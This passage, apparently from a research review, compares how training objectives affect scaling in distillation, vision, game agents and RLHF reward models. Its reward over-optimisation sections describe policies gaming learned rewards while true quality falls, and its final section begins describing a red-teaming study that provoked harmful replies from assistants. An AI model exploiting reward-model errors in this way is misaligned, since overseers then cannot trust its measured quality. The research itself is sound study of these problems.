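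The results also allow a rare comparison of slopes in model size. Bao and colleagues trained other students to imitate the smallest teacher's written answers. With direct reinforcement learning, that gives three kinds of supervision at the same two model sizes. The last column shows the exponent of the power law that would connect the error rates at those two sizes.

| Supervision | Student with 0.5 billion parameters | Student with 14 billion parameters | Exponent |
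|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest teacher's answers | About 39% | 49% | About 0.05 |
| On-policy distillation from the smallest teacher | About 40% | 78% | 0.30 |
| The student's own reinforcement learning | 40% | About 87% | 0.47 |

The three methods perform almost equally at the smallest size but differ by up to 38 points at the largest, and their order is the same in log-odds. Imitation left the 14-billion-parameter student more than 20 points below its starting accuracy, because a strong model that copies a weak model's answers starts to write like the weak model. With on-policy distillation, the student keeps its own way of solving problems, which the teacher only adjusts.

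This is stronger evidence for a difference in slope than most comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the gaps are large and the models belong to one family. The exact exponents are much less certain, because they come from two model sizes with one run each, and the distillation figures use the best accuracy each run reached on the test problems. Holding the teacher fixed also puts both kinds of distillation at a disadvantage that grows with the student's size, since reinforcement learning benefits from a larger student while the teacher stays small. When the teacher was the same size as the student, on-policy distillation came within half a point of reinforcement learning at all five sizes, which suggests nearly equal slopes.

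Bao and colleagues fitted the best accuracy in each run, G, with a joint law:

1 − G = 0.97 · N_S^(−0.30) · N_T^(0.27) · (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, and G_T is the teacher's accuracy. A teacher larger than the student counts as if it were the student's size, because the extra size helped little and sometimes hurt. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7 percent with the largest one.

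The positive exponent on N_T means that, of two equally accurate teachers, the smaller one is better. The team checked this with a 3-billion-parameter teacher taken from early in its reinforcement learning, when it scored 66.0 percent. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 73.8 percent with this teacher, but 77.5 percent with a fully trained teacher half the size of the first, which scored only 63.6 percent. The early teacher's accuracy may have come mostly from its size, which the student already exceeded, and little from reinforcement learning that the student could benefit from.

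A variant of the method fits this explanation. It rewards tokens that became more likely during the teacher's reinforcement learning, instead of those with high probability under the teacher overall. The variant achieved a higher best accuracy in 12 of 17 pairs and added two to four points with the smallest teacher. When the skill was passed through a chain of successively larger students, each chain ended slightly below direct distillation from the smallest teacher.

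### How many tokens need labels

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model labels every token of the student model's answer, so an answer of 7,000 tokens yields 7,000 training targets. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, found that labels beyond the first 1,024 tokens hardly improved accuracy on competition problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 64 of its own answers to one maths problem, using labels for only the opening tokens of each answer, and varied the number of tokens labelled from 128 to 7,168.

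To test whether later tokens were simply less useful, the team split the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training on a block reduced disagreement with the teacher by about 92 percent on that block and by between 47 and 70 percent on each of the others, where the copy had received no labels. The last block was as easy to learn as the first, but much of what a copy learned from it could also be learned from the other blocks.

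This limits how much we can infer about scaling from the earlier calculation of information per example. A teacher's probabilities contain far more numbers than a single reward, but a student that has already learned from the first thousand tokens learns much less from the next thousand. If researchers plot accuracy against the number of labelled tokens, the curve for distillation will look shallow when they lengthen the answers, and possibly steeper when they add new problems.

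Yao and colleagues used the redundancy to save computation. They drew a random length limit for each batch of answers, so most batches were short but some reached the full 7,168 tokens. In maths, this gave slightly higher accuracy than full-length training with about 45 percent of the computation per update. In programming, accuracy remained competitive with about 60 percent of the computation. The tests used a single student size, so they show an offset in training computation but don't determine the slope in model size.

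### Training on text that models wrote

Models also learn from other models unintentionally, as generated text spreads across the internet. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting harm as a change in the scaling law. In its simplest theoretical model, facts are separate, and the i-th most common fact appears with probability proportional to i^(−b). A learner knows a fact once it has seen it. After T examples, it has seen roughly the T^(1/b) most common facts, and the error from the remaining ones is of order T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/b.

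Suppose a teacher learns from T₀ real examples and then generates T examples for a student. The teacher never mentions the rare facts it hasn't seen, so the student's error is of order

T^(−c) + T₀^(−c)

With b = 2, c is 0.5. The table shows the errors, without constants, for a teacher that learned from one million real examples.

| Student's examples | Error with real text | Error with generated text |
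|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

Generated text works almost as well as real text at first, but then the error curve flattens. The exponent in the first term doesn't change, but the student's error can't fall below a floor. A power law fitted across the bend would wrongly show a shallower slope. If the teacher's real data grow in proportion to the student's generated data, the floor falls too and only an offset remains. Mixing in enough real text to cover the rare facts can also make the error start to fall again after a plateau. Experiments with Llama 2 and with a small Transformer trained on arithmetic supported the theory.

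Filtering the generated data might repair the scaling curve, since recognising a good example is often easier than producing one. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. Training on unfiltered generated data harmed performance on both tasks, but selecting examples with a verifier, even an imperfect one, prevented the harm. An imperfect verifier can still raise the share of correct examples considerably. If 60 percent of the generated examples are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones, then 87 percent of the accepted examples are correct.

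However, a verifier can remove mistakes but can't add information missing from the examples. In the model of separate facts, every generated example is correct, so filtering would leave the floor unchanged. Filtering can help more on problems that the teacher solves rarely rather than never. If the teacher solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of including a correct solution, which a reliable verifier can find. Whether the student's curve keeps falling then depends on how many attempts the developer can run as the remaining problems get harder.

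## Training objectives in vision and in game-playing agents

Most of the language model experiments that changed the training signal also changed the data, the teacher or the settings. Vision research allows a cleaner test because the same web images can train a network with or without their captions. Similarly, a game-playing agent can learn from an expert's moves or from the score.

### Captions or images alone

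The best-known way to learn from captions is contrastive training, which CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) uses. The network learns to match each image in a batch to its own caption. Self-supervised training uses only the images. DINOv2 learns to represent different views of one image similarly, and a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained networks of five sizes on the same two billion web images, using CLIP with the captions and DINOv2 without them. They then froze each network, connected it to a language model with eight billion parameters, and trained the language model to answer questions about images. They evaluated the results on 16 tests in four equally weighted groups. The table shows the overall average and the scores for two of the groups, one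 on reading text and charts and one on visual detail such as position and depth.

| Parameters | Average, captions | Average, images alone | Text and charts, captions | Text and charts, images alone | Visual detail, captions | Visual detail, images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
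| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | 35.3 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

From the smallest size to the largest, the average score rose by 4.9 points for models trained on images alone and by 0.7 points for models trained with captions. The image-only curve is steeper over this range, and the two curves cross between three and five billion parameters. Masked autoencoders also improved steadily, from 49.2 at one billion parameters to 51.5 at five billion, so DINOv2 isn't the only image-only method that improves with size.

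However, the crossing depends on the choice of tests. At every size, networks trained with captions were better at text and charts, and networks trained on images alone were better at visual detail. If text and charts made up 40 percent of the average instead of 25 percent, the networks trained with captions would have the higher average at every size.

It is also unclear whether captions gave a shallower slope or made performance level off early. Two billion pairs may be too few for the larger networks. A released CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion pairs scored 54.8 on the same tests, higher than any caption-trained network in the table. Training settings may also have contributed, because Fan and colleagues used each method's published recipe at every size without retuning it. Under these recipes, CLIP made about 61,000 updates with batches of 32,768 pairs, while DINOv2 made about 650,000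 with batches of 3,072 images.

The image-only slope also depended on the training images. When Fan and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet, a much smaller and less varied collection, the average score stayed at about 46 as the network grew from one to five billion parameters. The same objective can therefore have a clear slope on one dataset and none on another. Selecting images also had a large effect. A two-billion-parameter network trained repeatedly on the 1.3 percent of web images that showed charts, tables or documents averaged 53.7, almost the score of the seven-billion-parameter network trained on all the images. It scored 40.4 on text and charts, compared with 36.1 for the caption-trained network of the same size.

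More training had opposite effects on different tasks. As the number of images seen by the largest image-only network rose from two to eight billion, its score on text and charts rose from 31.4 to 39.4, but its score for labelling image regions with a linear readout fell from 49.1 to 42.1. Results from either task alone would therefore be a misleading guide to how the objective scales with data.

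### Adding a captioning loss

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which uses the contrastive loss and also learns to write the caption word by word. They trained 15 configurations of each on 1.3 million to 3 billion examples and tuned the batch size and learning rate for each run. For each amount of computation C, they took the lowest error any configuration had reached and fitted

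L(C) = A·(C + B)^(−α) + E

B matters only for very small budgets, where a network is hardly better than guessing. The main test was ImageNet classification without training on ImageNet's labels. The table gives the errors implied by the fitted constants.

| Training computation (FLOPs) | Error, CLIP | Error, MaMMUT | Reducible error, CLIP | Reducible error, MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 42.1% | 44.8% | 31.0% | 37.2% |
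| 10^20 | 29.5% | 29.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| 10^21 | 22.0% | 20.4% | 10.9% | 12.8% |

CLIP performs better than MaMMUT with little computation, but MaMMUT overtakes it between about 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. This happened on three datasets, for both classification and finding the image that matches a caption. Two curves that differ only by a constant offset can't cross, so these must differ in some other way.

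In the ImageNet fit, MaMMUT outperforms CLIP only because its irreducible error is lower. The exponents are nearly equal, and MaMMUT's reducible error is larger than CLIP's throughout the table. Other fits from the same study support a different explanation.

| Test | Learning rate | α, CLIP | α, MaMMUT | Floor, CLIP | Floor, MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Decaying | 0.227 | 0.233 | 11.1% | 7.6% |
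| Image retrieval | Decaying | 0.230 | 0.263 | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet | Constant | 0.168 | 0.379 | 12.1% | 19.8% |
| Image retrieval | Constant | 0.123 | 0.335 | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Labelling regions, after further training | Decaying | 0.209 | 0.357 | 46.8% | 49.8% |

With a constant learning rate, MaMMUT has a much steeper slope on ImageNet and a worse floor. If taken literally, those constants imply that CLIP would retake the lead at just under 10^22 FLOPs. The data establish the crossing far better than its cause. Nezhurina and colleagues warn that the exponents alone don't show which method scales better, so they compare the steepness of the whole curves at chosen compute budgets.

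Their largest runs give some reason to doubt that the gap keeps growing. For the biggest pair of networks, curves fitted to smaller budgets predicted accuracies of 77.9 percent for CLIP and 80.1 percent for MaMMUT, a gap of 2.2 points. The measured accuracies were 78.4 and 79.4 percent, a gap of 1.0. For a smaller pair trained on 12.8 billion examples, the predicted gap was 2.4 points and the measured gap was 1.1. The team attributes the smaller MaMMUT model's shortfall to repeated data, since each example appeared about nine times, but the CLIP model was trained with the same repetition and came within half a point of its prediction.

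The methods differed in architecture as well as training objective. MaMMUT has extra layers that connect the text to the image, and therefore more parameters. It also did better than CoCa, which combines the same two losses in a different network, so the design of the text network matters too.

A network trained only to write captions did worse than CLIP. This comparison resembles Askell and colleagues' comparison of imitation with the pairwise loss, and it has the same main weakness, which is that the two networks produced their answers by different methods. The captioning network had to classify images by the log-probability of each label, while CLIP could compare its representations of image and text directly. When Nezhurina and colleagues tested networks that allow both methods, direct comparison worked much better, so part of captioning's disadvantage comes from its classification method.

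### Imitation and reinforcement learning in NetHack

*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in NetHack* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time. One set of agents learned to copy the moves of AutoAscend, a rule-based program that played better than any neural network at the time. The other set learned from the game score by reinforcement learning. At the best model size for each compute budget C, the average score grew as C^0.55 with imitation and as C^0.32 with reinforcement learning. Ten times the compute therefore multiplied the score by 3.5 with imitation and by 2.1 with reinforcement learning.

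These look like the matched exponents that most language studies lack, and both sets of agents used LSTMs. But the reinforcement learning agents played a simplified version of the game, with fewer actions and only one character. Their compute budgets stopped at 10^17 FLOPs, compared with 10^18 for imitation. The team kept the settings fixed across sizes, ran reinforcement learning only once per point, and warned of "considerable uncertainty" in the exponents. They also counted a third more computation per step for reinforcement learning, which affects only the offset.

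The imitation exponent did not hold at larger scales. The team used early fits to choose a model and dataset that they predicted would match AutoAscend's score of about 10,000. The resulting agent scored 2,740 with random characters and 5,218 with an easier, fixed character.

In the later version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls and colleagues gave the imitation agents a Transformer and information about the items they carried. They also replaced the pure power law with a curve that levels off well below the expert's average of about 17,000 with the fixed character. The best agent reached 7,784. The reinforcement learning agents kept their LSTM and their exponent of 0.32, so the comparison between the two methods is even less equal than in the earlier version.

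One reason for the early plateau may be that AutoAscend keeps track of events over thousands of steps. Letting the agent see more past steps, up to about 4,096, considerably reduced its imitation loss. A training signal can therefore seem more limited than it is because the learner lacks information that the expert used.

Imitation is also limited by the expert's performance. Tuyls and colleagues trained imitation agents on eight Atari games, using networks trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. In seven games, the agents improved smoothly until they matched the expert's score. In the eighth, the budgets were too small for them to reach it. Reinforcement learning could exceed the expert's score, but the Atari experiments have no scaling curve for it.

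The exponent also depends on what is measured. For the first NetHack imitation agents, the error in predicting the expert's moves fell with an exponent of 0.24, less than half the exponent for the game score. Zheng and colleagues' results with Elo are another reason to interpret the slope of a game score cautiously.

### Imitation that learns from its own behaviour

Adversarial imitation combines expert demonstrations with practice in the environment. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this method needs no further answers from the expert but does need extensive interaction with the environment. Like DAgger, it should limit the compounding errors of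 plain imitation.

DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) compared imitation learning with and without adversarial training in a virtual playroom, where one person gave an instruction or asked a question and another responded. The team trained agents on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the recorded human behaviour. Each doubling of the data raised performance by roughly the same amount, and the increase was larger with adversarial training. This difference appeared mainly when agents followed instructions, such as lifting an object or putting it near another, and was much smaller when they answered questions.

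This is some evidence for a steeper slope in the amount of human data, but the team fitted no exponents. With all the data, human judges rated 37 percent of the plain agent's attempts as successful, compared with 47 percent for the adversarial agent and more than 90 percent for people. In that range, an advantage that is constant in log-odds would also look like a growing gap in percentage points. The adversarial agent also had additional practice, so its slope per demonstration is weak evidence about its slope in computation.

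The adversarial agents did better at the tasks but worse at predicting what people had done in recordings they hadn't trained on, so judging them by prediction would have reversed the result. DeepMind's follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), found a similar mismatch for model size. Larger agents clearly did better on scripted tasks and in human ratings, but their loss on held-out recordings hardly differed from that of smaller agents.

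*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) found that more data did not measurably improve the goal difference of agents trained by plain imitation to play a competitive board game. It used four amounts of artificial demonstrations, from 80,000 to five million steps, with five runs at each. The agent with the most data touched the ball more often and reacted better, but the goal difference stayed about 0.015 per game below the expert's at every size. That gap leaves little room for improvement, and the network had only two layers of 64 units, so the result may reflect a limit of the test or the network rather than a flat slope for imitation in general.

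The source of the demonstrations may matter too. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. The playroom agents copied people, while the agents in NetHack, Atari and the board game copied artificial experts, so it is risky to combine these results into one account of how imitation scales.

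### Very deep networks

Reinforcement learning agents usually have networks of only two to five layers. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, report that increasing depth to as many as 1,024 layers improved the performance of agents trained with a contrastive objective 2-fold to 50-fold on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, and led to new kinds of behaviour. The agents received no demonstrations or rewards and had to explore to learn how to reach any goal they were given.

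The benefit of depth varies widely by task, but the multiple by which success rises is a poor measure of slope. An increase from 1 to 50 percent is a 50-fold gain, while one from 45 to 90 percent is only twofold. Showing that the curve is steeper than under standard value learning, in which a network estimates future reward partly from its own later estimates, would also require increasing depth by the same steps under that method.

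### How far the results apply to language models

In the vision results, the objective that performs worse at small scale can perform better at larger scale, even when both objectives use the same images. These results can't be used to predict which objective would have the steeper curve for language models, because captions add information that images alone lack, whereas human rankings and demonstrations both record judgments about the same kind of answer.

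The tests also measure different things, and an objective can produce useful internal representations without producing good answers. Fan and colleagues examined what a language model could extract from a frozen vision network after millions of further training examples, while RLHF studies usually examine the answers that the trained model writes.

Whether a model starts from scratch or from pretraining may matter most. The vision networks and the NetHack agents were trained from scratch, while language models usually learn from rankings and rewards after pretraining. Starting from a pretrained model could remove much of the slow early part of the NetHack curve for reinforcement learning. Tuyls and colleagues raise this possibility for agents that first imitate and then learn from rewards, but they did not measure a scaling curve for such agents.

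## Learned reward models and the gap between measured and real quality

NetHack computes its own score, but RLHF relies on a learned reward model, so how well the policy scales also depends on that model's size, data and errors. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any answer that the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates, so the reward can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

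### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed too many measurements to pay for human judgments, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the larger model. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model.

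The team plotted the true reward R against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-n selection, they fitted

R = d(α − β·d)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β·log d)

Here, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. With best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n determines d. The table shows the true reward for α = 1 and two values of β, chosen for illustration.

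| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward, β = 0.25 | True reward, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With β = 0.25, the peak is 1.00 at about 147 answers, and choosing from 60,000 answers gives a lower true reward than choosing from ten. With β = 0.20, the peak is 1.25 at about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

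Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. This logarithmic decline can't continue forever. If β started at 0.25 and fell by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero after five increases, and the formula would predict no over-optimisation.

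Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, and the true reward and noise are both normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, then 80 percent of any rise in the score is a rise in true reward, however far optimisation goes. Such noise makes the curve shallower but never turns it downwards. Gao and colleagues think the downturn comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

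With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, so an experiment with very few comparisons would have missed most of the benefit of size.

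The stand-in judge always chose the answer it scored higher. People are less consistent and sometimes prefer answers that only look good, and the fits account for neither problem.

### How reward models improve with scale

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how well reward models predict people's choices. The Anthropic team used the same seven model sizes as Askell and colleagues, up to 52 billion parameters. When people had judged which of two replies was more helpful, accuracy was roughly

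0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, ten times as many comparisons add 3.5 percentage points and ten times as many parameters add 1.6. With base 10, the gains are 1.5 and 0.7 points. With either base, matching a tenfold increase in data takes about 140 times as many parameters.

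This balance depends on the task. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments with summaries, doubling the model size helped more than doubling the data. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on those summaries, the models' behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula captured the change. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries.

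Preferred replies also get harder for a reward model to identify as the policy improves. The team's final reward model identified the preferred reply in 74 percent of pairs from the earliest models, 70 percent from best-of-n selection and 67 percent from RLHF policies. Accuracy on old data can therefore overstate how well a reward model will guide a better policy.

Collecting new comparisons from improved policies helps. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts a gain. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward ends up β·d·log k higher than with a single round, provided the coefficients stay the same.

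Pretraining reward models on cheaper data has had mixed results. In *WorldPM*, for example, training on more forum votes didn't improve the 1.5-billion-parameter model on any of the six tests with definite answers. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two but got worse on some harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six.

Style partly explains why the tests of subjective preference showed no trend with scale. Early in training, the reward model was right 82 percent of the time when people preferred the longer answer but only 57 percent of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Further training improved only the second figure. The reward model's scores therefore came to depend less on length, while some of the tests' judges still favoured long answers. Adjusting for length and formatting put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these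 tests, but more training data still didn't help.

The amount of training that seemed best also depended on the judge. In WorldPM, the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 answers. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, performance improved up to 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge simply picks the better output, performance peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

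Pretraining on forum votes also reduced the benefit of collecting more comparisons later. Without this pretraining, the largest model's accuracy on a code test was 60.8 percent after fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons and 72.2 percent after fine-tuning on a different set of 800,000. With it, the accuracies were 69.3 and 73.5 percent, so the gain from the larger set fell from 11.4 to 4.2 points, although the two sets differ in more than size.

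*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* fits power laws to the losses of five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and reports exponents of 0.0425 for model size and 0.0342 for training computation. A model ten times larger has about 9 percent less loss. This loss is measured on the pretraining task of telling policies apart, which is only a rough guide to how useful the rewards are. The final reward models, POLAR, have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. They predicted human preferences about equally well, but training with the larger one produced better policies. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved its average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 52.7 with the smaller reward model and to 56.3 with the larger one.

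POLAR scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so the team could use the same requests and references to train policies either to imitate the references or to earn high scores from POLAR. The table shows the average benchmark scores of two Qwen2.5 policies.

| Policy | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.0 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
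| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 65.8 | 70.5 |

If we treat these averages as accuracies, policies trained by reinforcement learning made about 14 percent fewer errors than imitation policies at both sizes. A power law through the two sizes has an exponent of about 0.19 for both methods, so the advantage looks like a constant offset, equivalent to making the imitation model about 2.2 times larger. But two sizes can't establish a scaling law, and reinforcement learning also used information from POLAR's pretraining that the references don't contain.

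### Larger policies with the same reward model

Larger policies may gain less from a given reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same small reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found this pattern over a wider range. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. The gain also shrank as the policy grew when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the policy becoming larger than its reward model can't fully explain the decline.

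A ceiling on test scores probably doesn't explain the largest policy's smaller gain either. The smallest policy started with an average accuracy of about 32 percent, so its gain of 4.4 points raised its log-odds by about 0.19. The largest policy gained 1.9 points and would have had to start at about 88 percent for its log-odds to rise as much, which is unlikely for a 2024 model on tests this hard. RLHF therefore seems to have made accuracy increase less steeply with policy size.

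Other ways of scaling RLHF also had diminishing returns:

- **Reward-model size:** Increasing the reward model from 9 to 32 billion parameters raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five tests by 1.2 points with four responses per prompt and by 0.6 points with 16. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model produced better policies.
- **Responses per prompt:** Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses from one to four. Going from eight to 16 added less, and performance on the chat test fell.
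- **Training prompts:** As training progressed through more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising but accuracy on most reasoning tests soon levelled off, much as in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

Data for the reward model scaled better. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions and found that adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. They also found that reward models trained on labels for each step were better at picking the best of 64 solutions to MATH problems than those trained on labels for the final answer, at both 9 and 32 billion parameters. But the step labels covered only maths, and the advantage didn't carry over reliably to other subjects. The smaller model trained on step labels did better than its counterpart on programming and worse on science questions, while the larger one did the reverse.

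Bai and colleagues' results at smaller sizes suggest the opposite. On standard language tests with no examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of small models but raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, so accuracy rose more steeply with model size. The smaller policies may have been at a disadvantage because 52-billion-parameter models wrote almost all of the replies used to train the reward models. When Bai and colleagues instead plotted reward against d, policies of different sizes that shared a reward model improved along roughly parallel lines.

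### How long different rewards keep working

The type of reward can also determine how long training remains useful. Shen, Liu and colleagues compared several types of reward at ByteDance in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). On tasks where a program checked the answers, test scores kept improving throughout training. With a learned judge that could see the correct answer, they improved until about step 2,800. With rewards based only on learned preferences, they improved until about step 2,100 and then fell.

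A short experiment could therefore show similar slopes for rewards that later produce very different results. However, each type of reward covered different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

When the team expanded the training set from one million to six million prompts, overall performance didn't improve, and it declined after about step 3,500. On about 90 percent of the new prompts, the learned judge rated the policy's answer above the reference answer. The team checked these answers by hand, and many were worse than the reference answers.

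Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest rewards and trained on programming and maths first. This raised the overall score by 1.1 points for both the model with about 25 billion parameters and the one with about 150 billion, which looks more like an offset than a change in slope. Keeping 20 or 50 percent gave worse results.

### Judges that reason before answering

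A reward model can also be a language model that writes its verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether these models train better policies when they reason before giving a verdict, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

The team trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as labels. The evaluator agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. The team then used it to label pairs of stories for training judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a verdict directly and learned by imitating the evaluator's verdicts. Others wrote out their reasoning first and learned through GRPO.

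The policies ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each generated pairs of stories and was trained with DPO on a judge's choices between them. The evaluator then compared the policies' stories to produce Elo scores.

The reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often at every size, but the direct-answer judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the difference between the matched policies' highest Elo scores during training, with positive numbers favouring the direct-answer judge.

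| Policy size | Judge size | Elo difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |

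With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the advantage of direct-answer judges over reasoning judges grew with every increase in policy size. Because Elo is a form of log-odds, this suggests that direct-answer judges give a steeper slope in policy size. A fit to all 16 runs gives a gain of 176 Elo points per doubling of policy size with direct-answer judges and 119 with reasoning judges. The gains per doubling of judge size are closer, at 136 and 116 points, and the differences in the table show no clear trend.

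These slopes are uncertain because the team trained only one policy per setting, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the results can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

The length of training also affects the comparison. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the evaluator peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's at about step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps. Comparing the policies at the final step would therefore underestimate the larger policies' best performance. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's Elo score rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to its own judge but fell from 803 to 501 according to the evaluator.

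More accurate judges didn't always train better policies, even when the method stayed the same. One reasoning judge was 79 percent accurate after 250 training steps and 82 percent accurate after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

The evaluator may have favoured the direct-answer judges, since it also answers directly and all the models belong to the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare the best stories. Stories from policies trained with direct-answer judges won 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The Elo differences in the table imply about 27 and 33 wins. With the smaller judge, 94 percent of the direct-answer policy's stories opened with the same line, a flaw that an evaluator can't detect when it sees only one story from each policy at a time.

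## Harmful and flattering behaviour across model sizes

Accuracy and Elo scores usually rise with model size, and training signals mainly affect how fast they rise. Safety-relevant behaviour can improve or worsen with size. A larger model may refuse harmful requests more reliably but also flatter its users more, and a training signal could reverse either trend as well as change its steepness.

### Provoking harmful replies

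Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked people to make AI assistants behave badly, and measured whether this got harder as the assistants grew. The Anthropic team started with language models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and turned each into four kinds of assistant:

- **Plain:** the prompt contained one example conversation.
- **Prompted:** 14 example conversations showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
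- **Best-of-16:** the prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a preference model of the same size kept the two least harmful.
- **RLHF:** the prompted model learned by reinforcement learning to score well on that preference model.

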